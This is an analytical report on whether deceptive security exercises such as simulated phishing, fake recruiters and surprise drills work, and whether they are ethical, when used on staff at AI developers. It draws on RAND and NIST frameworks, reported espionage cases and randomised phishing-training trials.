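# Deceptive security exercises on staff at AI developers: effectiveness and ethics

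## What the exercises are and why AI developers might run them

A deceptive security exercise is a test in which an employer leads its own staff to believe that a staged event is real, then watches what they do. The most familiar example is the fake phishing email. Some employers go further and send people with false identities to talk secrets out of their staff, or stage a mock attack on a security team that believes it is real. These exercises are older than the AI industry, and most of the measured evidence about them comes from hospitals, banks and other large employers. They have become relevant to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because spies and thieves now have good reason to want what those companies hold. Much of that is knowledge held by researchers who are used to talking about their work.

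### The exercises and their purposes

Phishing means sending a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful file, following a link or typing a password into a fake page. In simulated phishing, an employer, or a firm it hires, sends harmless versions of these messages to its own staff. For example, an engineer might receive an invitation to comment on a shared document. The link leads to an imitation of the company's login page, and software records who clicked, who entered a password and who alerted the security team. The pretext, here the shared document, is called the lure. The failure rate is the share of recipients who take the unsafe action, usually clicking, and the reporting rate is the share who alert the security team.

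In a staged approach, someone acting for the employer poses as an outsider or a colleague and asks for secrets, access or a favour. For example, a tester posing as a recruiter from a start-up might offer a researcher a well-paid consulting call, then steer the conversation towards how the researcher's employer trains its models. The tester wants to know how much the researcher gives away and whether they tell anyone about the call afterwards.

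A surprise drill rehearses an attack or emergency without telling the responders that it is a rehearsal. For example, a company's red team, a group authorised to attack its own organisation to find weaknesses, might use an account to copy an enormous file out of the network late on a Friday. Outside the red team, only two executives know about the drill, so when an alarm shows the copying, the people on duty wake their managers, cut off the account and start to work out what was taken.

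An employer may run any of these exercises to measure, to teach or to deter, and these purposes have conflicting requirements. An employer who wants to measure might estimate the share of staff who would fall for a given trick, or the minutes that pass before the first report. Staff must not know the test is coming, and the lure has to be about as hard to spot as the last one, or a change in the failure rate will reflect the lure rather than the staff. Measurement does not require anyone to know which individuals failed.

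An exercise meant to teach rather than measure has to show the person who clicked, soon and individually, what gave the message away. The usual method is embedded training, in which a page of advice opens as soon as they click. But people who see the page tend to warn their colleagues, which spoils the measurement.

Deterrence is aimed instead at employees who are tempted by an offer and might hesitate if the stranger making it could work for the security department. It only works if staff know that such tests happen, which someone taking a measurement would want them to forget. Deterrence is also the hardest purpose to find evidence for, since an employee who decides against leaking leaves no trace.

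### What an AI developer has to protect

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Another is research knowledge, the methods a company uses to build its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares the two kinds of loss. An attacker who copies the weights can run and alter the model at once, without doing any research. A stolen training method doesn't give the attacker a working model, but they can apply it to every model they build afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can be very valuable.

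Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's 2024 framework for securing weights already bars them from laptops at the second of its five security levels. A research insight, by contrast, can be a few sentences long. Participants in the 2026 study's workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Server security can't prevent such leaks, which is the best reason for an AI developer to test its staff as well as its computer systems.

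Intelligence services use the term "human intelligence" for getting secrets through people. The methods include bribery, extortion, seduction, training an agent to apply for a job at the target, and elicitation, in which a spy draws out information during what feels like ordinary shop talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, and workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and rated it highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. According to the study, researchers make good targets because they work in a culture that prizes openness, meet strangers at conferences, and cannot always tell a protected detail from a publishable one.

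The ranking is the experts' judgement and isn't based on a count of actual thefts. Only three of the twenty experts had human intelligence attacks among their specialities. Still, the ranking fits the nature of the asset, and experts from different backgrounds agreed on it, though they disagreed about much else, such as whether soundproofing and shielded rooms are worth the money.

The study cites a 2016 experiment from outside AI, in which friendly hackers tried to capture sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries just by looking at it. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. Because the experiment predates the present AI industry, its results suggest how vulnerable offices in general may be, but they can't be used as an estimate for a company that now expects spies.

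### Attempts on AI developers so far

In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had tried to phish its employees. Fiegerman (2024) reports in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that the attackers posed as ChatGPT users and sent staff customer-support emails with an attachment. Opening it would have let the attackers take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed to be targets and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of this kind. The episode shows that attackers send AI companies the kind of message that simulated phishing imitates, but because the emails were blocked, it doesn't show how staff would have reacted.

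In the most serious public case, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Justice Department's account, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI personnel found a recorder in an executive conference room on or about 30 September. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and the company determined that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors allege that cameras recorded the engineer on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, and that a bag he left in another room on 5 October held a similar device.

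According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The story also reports that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors also claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026), and that he planned to fly to Saudi Arabia (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026).

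No court has tested the allegations, and he is presumed innocent. His lawyer said that the arrest came as a surprise, that the engineer was proud to work at OpenAI, and that the one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered him to stay in custody until trial. His lawyers dispute that he is likely to flee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

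A third route in is to get hired under a false identity. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage and notes a further warning that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list many risks in such filings, but the statement about false identities describes something that has already happened.

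The exercises are more relevant to some of these cases than to others. A fake phishing email tests whether a well-meaning person can be fooled, so it is no use against an employee who has decided to spy. In a case like the one alleged at OpenAI, an employer could test whether other staff report a colleague who keeps appearing near a room he has no reason to be in, or an odd object behind a television. A staged approach could test whether staff report a tempting job offer from abroad. For false applicants, the employer would need to test recruiters and interviewers, since researchers may not meet an applicant until the hiring decision is near.

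### Staff measures in RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange defences for research knowledge in five cumulative levels, each matched to a class of attacker. They offer the levels as a rough gauge of how a company's protection compares with the threat it faces, and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. The table lists the defences that act on staff.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Staff measures that enter at this level |
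|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover research insights |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security awareness training; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Employee spot checks; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour |
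| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Canary traps; insider-risk surveillance; duty to report relationships; travel approval; compulsory holidays and job rotation; searches at the exit |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion (the study claims only that such defences could plausibly work) | Government-style clearance; no remote work; travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site |

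The awareness training at level 2 is modest. Researchers with access to insights must take a course on digital security and operational security (the everyday habits that keep secrets from leaking), so that they know someone may be trying to steal from them. The description does not require a test, deceptive or otherwise.

Employee spot checks involve no pretence, although they sound closer to the subject of this report. An employee may be surprised by one but knows throughout that it is an inspection. The security team occasionally picks people at random, looks over their workspaces and device use, and checks how they handle sensitive material, to catch what monitoring software misses, such as a printout on a desk. The team tracks the results over time to find recurring problems, target its training and revise its rules.

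Canary traps do deceive staff. The employer gives different people or teams slightly different versions of a secret document, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version appears outside the company, it points to the person or group that leaked or mishandled it. The study classifies the technique as deliberate misinformation. Unlike the three exercises, it involves no staged event or scored response. An employee who keeps the document safe never learns that it was false, unless the altered setting gets used in real work. The study's description doesn't mention that risk.

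At level 4, the study also calls for red-team exercises and independent assessments of each compartment (a walled-off group of secrets). The assessors look for misconfigured systems, hidden access paths and workflows that cross compartments, so they mainly test systems rather than people.

The study adds no measure that would have a company send its staff fake phishing emails or fake recruiters. This omission does not amount to advice against testing staff, because the 2026 benchmarks list only measures that are new or substantially changed. Each level also includes the measures from the corresponding level of RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights.

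### What the security standards ask for

The clearest official text on deceptive exercises is in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains for federal systems and that many private companies also use. Control AT-2(1), "Practical Exercises", as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Awareness and Training (AT)*, calls for organisations to include exercises "that simulate events and incidents" in basic security training.

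NIST's accompanying discussion, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AT-2(1) Practical Exercises*, includes deceptive exercises. Its examples include "no-notice social engineering attempts" to collect information or gain unauthorised access, and simulations of what happens after someone opens a malicious attachment or link. Social engineering means manipulating people into helping an attacker, so the examples cover both simulated phishing and staged approaches. NIST lists them under training, which suggests that their purpose is to teach, and this control gives no example of a surprise drill for responders.

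AT-2(1) is an option in the catalogue and applies only if an organisation chooses it or someone requires it. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has baselines, which are the minimum sets of controls a provider must meet. These include training on recognising signs of an insider threat and on social engineering, but not AT-2(1). However, penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with permission, fall under other controls and can also include phishing.

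In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) apply the same catalogue to AI. Their preliminary draft is meant to help defend AI developers against the most determined operations of the most capable states. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it adds guidance to existing controls without changing the base text. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that took advice from people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being named in the acknowledgements does not imply endorsement.

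The overlay does not address AT-2(1) and has no section on awareness and training, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new security features in chips. A company can start simulated phishing within weeks, so little can be inferred from its absence. Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well. They plan to map these in later revisions, starting from a US Defense Department standard that incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline. Because FedRAMP puts AT-2(1) in no baseline, the control would have to come from one of the other frameworks or be added deliberately.

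Most of the draft's requirements for staff concern vetting and monitoring. Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels. Employees fill in a background disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts. The drafters concede that private-sector vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether a company can reach this level of security without government help.

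That concession supports running some kind of test on staff. A duty to report foreign contacts works only to the extent that people are willing to comply, and a company that only counts the reports it receives can't tell how many contacts went unreported. If the company staged an approach, it would know whether that contact was reported, because it arranged the contact itself. The draft does not discuss whether that knowledge is worth the deception.

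### What the developers have disclosed

Most public information about staff security at the large AI developers comes from the press, often from unnamed sources, and much of it dates from the weeks after the arrest at OpenAI.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The most specific account of training is in The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's security briefings teach staff about entrapment through historical cases, without simulating an approach. In one case, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to the hotel rooms of American diplomats, and later tried female and male agents in turn.

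Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns since before late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with rivals, AsiaOne reports. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure.

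Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. According to The Korea Daily, the company also requires more than one employee to authorise access to core datasets. Google has used an AI system named Facade since 2018 to search employees' activity and document-access logs for suspicious behaviour. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

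These accounts cover training, vetting, monitoring and locked doors. None mentions a fake phishing email, a staged approach or a surprise drill, and none gives a failure rate or a reporting rate. As far as the press coverage of 2026 shows, no frontier AI developer has published the results of a deceptive test on its own staff.

The companies may well run such tests. They would have good reason to keep the results private, since an attacker could use a published failure rate to choose a method. But without published results, any claim that these exercises protect an AI developer is an inference from other workplaces, and it could overstate or understate the protection. Software engineers may spot a false login page more often than hospital staff do. They may also be overconfident, and the attackers at RAND's upper levels have months or years to study one person, unlike the sender of a bulk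 phishing email.

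## Simulated phishing: how it works and whether it changes behaviour

Researchers have studied simulated phishing more than any other deceptive exercise, though none of the main trials took place at an AI developer. The results conflict, but the best-controlled trials found that the training page people see after clicking a simulated phishing link has little or no effect.

### A campaign from start to finish

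An employer begins by choosing a lure, usually from a library that a security company sells. UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, used lures from the company Proofpoint. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten of them, including a suspended account, a shared document, a traffic ticket and a new vacation policy.

Next, the security team has to keep its own mail filter from blocking the email. It adds the test's web addresses and content to an allowlist, a list of exceptions, so that the filter delivers the emails and leaves their links alone. Mistakes at this step can ruin the data. In two months of the San Diego study, a wrong setting caused the filter to quarantine nearly all the test emails for one group of employees, and the researchers had to drop that group's results for the month.

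The allowlist also means that a failure rate only measures how staff treat phishing emails that reach their inboxes. Many real ones, such as the SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI, are stopped before that point.

Employers stagger the emails and vary the lure because colleagues warn each other. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 1,300 employees of a European holding company into 30 groups, partly to make it harder for people in the same department to warn each other. Each person's email arrived at a random time in the month.

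The link in each email is unique to its recipient, so the software can record who clicked and, if the link opens a fake login page, who typed something into it. Employers differ over which of these counts as a failure. San Diego counted clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a trial by researchers at ETH Zurich, also counted "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or switching on the macros (small programs) in an attached document. The company they worked with did not store or check the passwords, so someone who deliberately typed nonsense still counted as a failure.

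Staff usually report suspected phishing through a button in their email program. Those who call the help desk instead are not counted, as Rozema and Davis (2025) point out in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

Before calculating results, the employer has to remove clicks that no person made. Security software often follows the links in incoming mail to check whether they are dangerous. In San Diego, another wrong setting let Microsoft's link checker do this during some early campaigns, so the researchers deleted every click that came from a Microsoft network. Rozema and Davis say antivirus programs and browser extensions can cause the same error. The problem may be worse at an AI developer, where employees are probably more likely to let AI agents read their mail.

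The last step is the embedded training, which opens only for people who clicked. Everyone else may never find out that the message was a test.

### The San Diego trial

UC San Diego Health ran its campaigns as a randomised trial. It first assigned 19,789 employees at random to five groups of roughly 3,950, then sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months between January and October 2023.

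People in the control group who clicked saw only a 404 ("page not found") error. Of the four groups that got training pages, one saw a static page of general tips, and another saw a similar page that displayed the email they had just fallen for and highlighted its warning signs. The other two got an interactive exercise, with questions about either a stock example or the email they had clicked on. Within each group, people received the lures in one of four orders, so that no group got an easier sequence than another.

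Training slightly reduced the average failure rate across the ten lures, which was roughly 12 percent in the training groups and 13.8 percent in the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 14 percent), so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of lure mattered far more, with fewer than 2 percent of recipients falling for the weakest lure and nearly 31 percent for the strongest.

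The 1.7-point figure is an average over everyone in the training groups, including people who never clicked and so never saw a training page. The effect on those who did see one should be larger, but an employer who wants to protect the whole organisation needs to know the average effect.

In the first month, 9.7 percent of employees failed. By the eighth, 56 percent had failed at least once, and about a quarter at least twice. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the last. Passing a few tests is therefore weak evidence that someone is safe, and a scheme that trains only those who fail leaves most people untrained in any given month.

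Few of those who did reach a training page paid it much attention.

| Training page | Sessions lasting 0 seconds | Median time | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tips | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Tips about the email clicked | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Questions about a stock example | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Questions about the email clicked | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

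More than three-quarters of training sessions lasted under a minute. Some times may have been recorded as zero because the browser blocked the timing script, but completion rates were also low. People don't seem to have tired of the training, since they completed 23 percent of first sessions and 24 percent of later ones.

In the trial, people who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than people who got the same kind of exercise and didn't finish it. This is the trial's most encouraging result, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may be a selection effect, since people who complete optional security training may be more careful to begin with. They think selection is probably not the whole explanation, because people who completed a static page did no better than people who closed it. Each additional static page someone completed was associated with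 18.5 percent higher odds of failing.

A selection effect weakens that argument. Completing a static page takes a scroll and a click, but completing an interactive one means answering every question, so the people who finished the interactive exercise would tend to be unusually careful even if it taught them nothing. Comparing the groups as randomly assigned is fairer, and the two interactive groups hardly differed from the two static ones. With the ten lures weighted equally, all four groups had failure rates of about 12 percent.

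The trial also casts doubt on the value of the annual security course, which every employee had to take. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it.

The control group also received the fake emails, and some of its members may have guessed what the error page meant. The trial therefore measures what the training page adds to the emails, but can't show whether the emails alone make people more careful.

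### Why the studies disagree

Tóth and colleagues report a much bigger improvement than San Diego's. The failure rate at the holding company's 20 subsidiaries fell from 8.5 percent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. Anyone who failed had to finish a short course before resuming normal work. Earlier trials had tested voluntary training, and Tóth and colleagues conclude that compulsory training works.

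The study's design can't show that training reduced failures, because the company trained everyone who failed and so had no untrained group for comparison. The mix of lures also changed over the year, and staff joined and left. The lowest failure rate, 2.8 percent, came in August, when much of the company was on holiday.

About 70 percent of the people who failed once never failed again, which Tóth and colleagues also credit to the immediate feedback. But most of them would have passed their later tests without it. The average failure rate over the year was 5.1 percent, and someone with that risk on each of five remaining tests would have a 77 percent chance of passing all five.

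Some older studies that found a benefit have the same weakness. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated emails to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees, and found that personalised wording drew more clicks. Failure rates fell over time in their study and in an early field study by Kumaraguru and colleagues, who first proposed embedded training. According to Ho and colleagues, neither study compared trained staff with a true control group. Without one, an employer can easily mistake the effect of a different lure for learning. If San Diego had sent its vacation notice first and its password reset last, failures could have dropped from 31 percent to 2 percent with no change in anyone's judgement.

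Laboratory experiments, which produced much of the early enthusiasm, have better controls, but their participants are unusually willing to do the training. Volunteers in one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite spent 15 minutes on it, whereas over half of the training sessions in San Diego ended within ten seconds.

The ETH Zurich trial of 2021 was the first large challenge to embedded training. Over 15 months, a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees, only half of whom would see a training page if they failed. The half with training did worse. They took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647. A much smaller randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues in 2014 had found no significant benefit from embedded training.

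Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants to find out why training might backfire, and got 151 complete responses. Of those who remembered the training page, 43 percent said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 percent said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had stopped a real attack.

That explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire had a low response rate and can't show that feeling safe led anyone to click. The harm also didn't recur in San Diego, where all four training groups had slightly lower average failure rates than the control group. This evidence doesn't establish that training pages usually make people more likely to fall for phishing.

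Rozema and Davis ran their trial at an American financial technology firm, which is probably closer to an AI developer than a hospital is. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the firm randomly assigned its employees to a video course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no course. It then sent each of them one simulated phishing email. Among the 12,511 people who completed the trial, trained employees clicked slightly more often than untrained employees (10.5 percent against 9.8 percent) and reported the email slightly more often (9.7 percent against 8.9 percent). Neither difference was statistically significant.

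This is weaker evidence against training than the paper's title suggests. Compliance rules required most employees to take a course, so the control group had only 462 people. The margin of error on its click rate is nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial would not have detected an improvement as small as San Diego's. A further analysis found weak signs that training reduced clicks on the hardest lures and increased them on easier ones, but it split those 462 people three ways. The firm also gave the training before the test, so the trial provides little evidence about training pages that open after a click.

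#### The reminder effect

If people close the training page unread, any benefit must have another source. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate that source in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, another ETH Zurich study. A Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees, and counted employees as failing only if they submitted login details.

Some people who failed a test saw a training page. Others instead got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got neither and did not learn that they had failed. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9 percent of the control group went on to fail all three tests, compared with 0.7 percent of those shown the training page and 1.5 percent of those sent the warning email.

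The warning email worked as well as the training page, although it taught nothing about spotting phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists, and their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost none had read the training page, usually because they were busy or had seen at a glance that they had failed a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the rules and had clicked because they were rushing through their mail.

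Both percentages come from small counts. The 7.9 percent is ten people out of 127, and the 0.7 percent is one person out of 151. The study also never tested a reminder by itself. Every reminder came with either training material or a threat, and the threat may have caused part of the effect.

Other additions made no measurable difference. Compulsory training did not help people who had failed twice, and offering a box of chocolates for reporting a test did not increase reporting. Training given the next day worked as well as training given immediately, which makes it doubtful that the moment of the mistake is an especially good time to teach.

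If simulated phishing emails act as reminders whose effect fades, that would explain part of the disagreement between trials. The 2024 study sent emails about two weeks apart and found a benefit. The 2021 trial spread eight emails over 15 months and found none, perhaps because people stopped being watchful between emails. The San Diego trial fell in between, with monthly emails and a small benefit. This pattern is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the three workplaces differed in many other ways.

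A simulated phishing programme at an AI developer may therefore work only while it continues. Staff can also be reminded without deception, although no trial has yet compared fake phishing emails with honest reminders sent equally often.

### People who keep clicking

Most organisations find that some employees repeatedly fail simulated phishing tests. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) asked whether these people were already more careless or busier than others, or whether failing one test made them more likely to fail the next. They used 192,840 observations from a large American research university, which sent 17 simulated campaigns to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020.

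People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for people who had not. To separate the effect of the click from lasting differences between people, Hydari and colleagues weighted the records so that clickers and non-clickers had similar histories. They also used information such as each person's response to their first test as a stand-in for lasting traits. Depending on the model, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

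The researchers conclude that 85 to 90 percent of repeat clicking reflects people's character rather than habit. That share depends on using the lower estimate. With the upper estimate, the adjustments remove only about 39 percent of the apparent effect, so the balance between character and habit remains uncertain.

Hydari and colleagues suggest that failing one test makes the next failure more likely because people who click see a friendly page and suffer no consequences, which emboldens them. As evidence, they found that the effect of a click was larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page (8.0 points) than among those who left within ten seconds (6.9 points). The effect was also larger when the next email used similar persuasion tactics, rising from 4.1 points when the two emails had none in common to 11.1 points when their tactics were identical.

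The page's design also seemed to matter. The effect almost vanished when the page both explained how the email had exploited the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts and urged them to report such messages. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email were associated with a slightly larger effect.

The data are not enough to establish the emboldening theory. Nobody asked the employees what they thought, and people who read the page may differ from people who close it. Everyone who clicked got a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. The San Diego study could, because its control group got an error message, and its training pages slightly reduced later failures. The findings about design are also tentative, because the university paired each page with a particular lure instead of assigning pages at random. All the pages that discussed emotions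 followed lures that appealed to curiosity, and those lures led to less repeat clicking regardless of the page.

### Fifty people who can reach the weights

Suppose an attacker emails all 50 people at an AI developer who can access the model weights. If each person clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

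At a failure rate of 10 percent, an attacker who emails 50 people has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least one click. If training achieves the 1.7-point improvement seen at San Diego, the failure rate falls to 8.3 percent and the attacker's chance to 98.7 percent. The expected number of clicks falls from five to just over four.

The company would need a failure rate of about 1.4 percent to cut the attacker's chance of success to a half, and about 0.2 percent to cut it to a tenth. Even the weakest lures in the San Diego study had higher failure rates than these, and an attacker would choose a stronger lure.

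The assumption of independence somewhat overstates the attacker's chances. All 50 people receive the same lure, and if it is a bad one, they are all likely to see through it. If half of all lures fool 2 percent of people and the other half fool 18 percent, the average failure rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that a random lure gets at least one click falls to 82 percent. Warnings between colleagues would lower it further. An attacker can regain much of the lost advantage by trying several lures.

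Even after someone clicks, the attacker may still need a working password, a second proof of identity and a route from that person's account to the weights in order to steal them. Measures that make a stolen password useless protect all 50 people, however many click. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, a public summary of the trial, recommends putting effort into such measures, including two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct site.

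### Staff as detectors

An attacker who sends the same phishing email to 50 people needs only one of them to click. If even one of them reports it, the security team can delete the email from the other inboxes, block the fake login page and reset the password of anyone who has already typed it in.

The 2021 ETH Zurich trial gives the best evidence on how fast employees can report phishing. It took place at a company that had added a reporting button to its email program for about 21,000 employees. Around 10 percent of the reports of a simulated email came within five minutes of delivery, 20 percent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would very probably arrive in the first five minutes.

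That last claim is reliable only near the top of the range. With 25 reports per 100 people, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is about 92 percent, but with eight it is about 55 percent. Employees who used computers heavily, such as those in IT, marketing and accounting, reported 22 percent of the simulated emails they received, about twice the rate of those who rarely used computers. If the 50 people with access to the weights behaved like these heavy users, and again acted independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 67 percent within five minutes and about 97 percent within half an hour.

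A report in that time could help much more than training does. If the security team removes the email when only ten of the 50 have read it, then at a failure rate of 10 percent, the expected number of clicks falls from five to one, and the chance of at least one click falls from 99.5 to 65 percent. Even if someone has clicked, a report may let the team cut off the attacker before they use a stolen password to reach the model weights.

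The benefit depends on the report arriving early and the security team acting immediately. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 lures that drew both. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. The median report took 21 minutes. They conclude that a company would need an automated response to use such a short lead.

Reporting on this scale did not overwhelm the Swiss team's partner company. Lain and colleagues found that 68 percent of reports were accurate, or 79 percent if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Software sorted the reports first and left about 1.5 emails a day for a person to judge. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and in the last five they identified real attacks, including 252 large phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

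It is less clear that simulated phishing makes people report more. Everyone in the 2021 trial had the reporting button, so the results show how useful a button can be but not whether the fake emails made people use it more. In the records that Hydari and colleagues studied, clicking on a fake email and being shown the training page raised the chance of reporting the next email by only 0.8 percentage points.

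Lain and colleagues found that people who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. But their comparison group included people who had only ever reported harmless emails, and who may have been worse at reporting from the start. Simulated phishing is clearly useful for measurement, because an employer that sends a test email knows exactly when it arrived and can time the first report.

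These results may not carry over fully to an AI developer. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to companies of specialised IT workers, such as software firms. Their emails also imitated mass campaigns. If an attacker emails only one researcher, no colleague can report the message first.

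## Staged approaches: fake recruiters, impostors and offers

A staged approach imitates an attacker who picks out one employee and talks to them. Each test takes far more work than a phishing email. Most of the published evidence comes from universities, security checkpoints and police forces.

### The main forms

In an impersonation call, a tester poses as an executive or help-desk worker and phones an employee to ask for something only a real colleague should get, such as a new password. In an entry test, a stranger tries to get into the building or a restricted part of it. In an elicitation test, a supposed recruiter or consultant tries to draw out research details. A tester could also pose as a journalist, though this might frighten staff who want to expose wrongdoing. In an offer test, a stranger offers money or a favour for secrets or access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44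 ways of stealing AI research, including a real counterpart of each of these tests.

The first question about any staged approach is whether it tests vigilance or loyalty. A vigilance test shows whether an employee checks who they are dealing with and reports anything odd, while a loyalty test shows whether they would knowingly betray their employer. Calls, entry tests and elicitation usually test vigilance, and offers of money usually test loyalty, but a fake recruiter can test both. She tests a researcher's vigilance if she asks him over coffee how his team trains its models, and his loyalty if she offers him $50,000 for the training recipe.

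A vigilance test supports firmer conclusions than a loyalty test because it observes the behaviour the company wants to measure. If a company stages 40 approaches and gets 24 reports, it can estimate its reporting rate at 60 percent, plus or minus about 15 percentage points, without naming anyone. In a loyalty test, the company must judge from one staged offer how a person would respond to a different offer from a different stranger. The disloyalty such a test is meant to detect is also rare. If two people in a company of 2,000 would sell secrets, a random sample of 40 has only a 4 percent chance of including either of them.

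### Setting up a test

The person who authorises a staged approach must be senior enough to answer for it and must keep it secret from the people tested. A second approver outside the security team is a sensible precaution, because a fake recruiter could interfere with a real investigation of the same employee. Police forces face this problem with integrity tests, which secretly give officers a staged opportunity to do wrong. A committee of the Parliament of Australia recommended that agency heads be able to authorise such tests but be required to notify the independent Integrity Commissioner, partly to avoid such clashes.

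The tester has to be someone the staff don't know, which usually means hiring a security firm. Archibald and Renaud (2019), who developed a framework for tests of this kind, add that an outside firm is more impartial. But permission to deceive staff can attract people who would abuse it. The essay *Don’t include social engineering in penetration tests* warns that it creates opportunities for "unprofessional and downright inappropriate behavior". An employer can reduce this risk by approving the pretext in advance and ruling out some kinds, such as romance, threats and family emergencies.

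The employer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. In Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*, Australia's police-integrity commission defines a pass as conduct consistent with the law and the organisation's rules, and requires the scenario to give the person a clear choice. An AI developer therefore needs a rule before it can run a test. A researcher can't fairly fail a test about consulting calls if nobody has told him whether he may take them. The employer also needs a category for no result, since someone who deletes a recruiter's message as spam has neither resisted an approach nor failed to report one.

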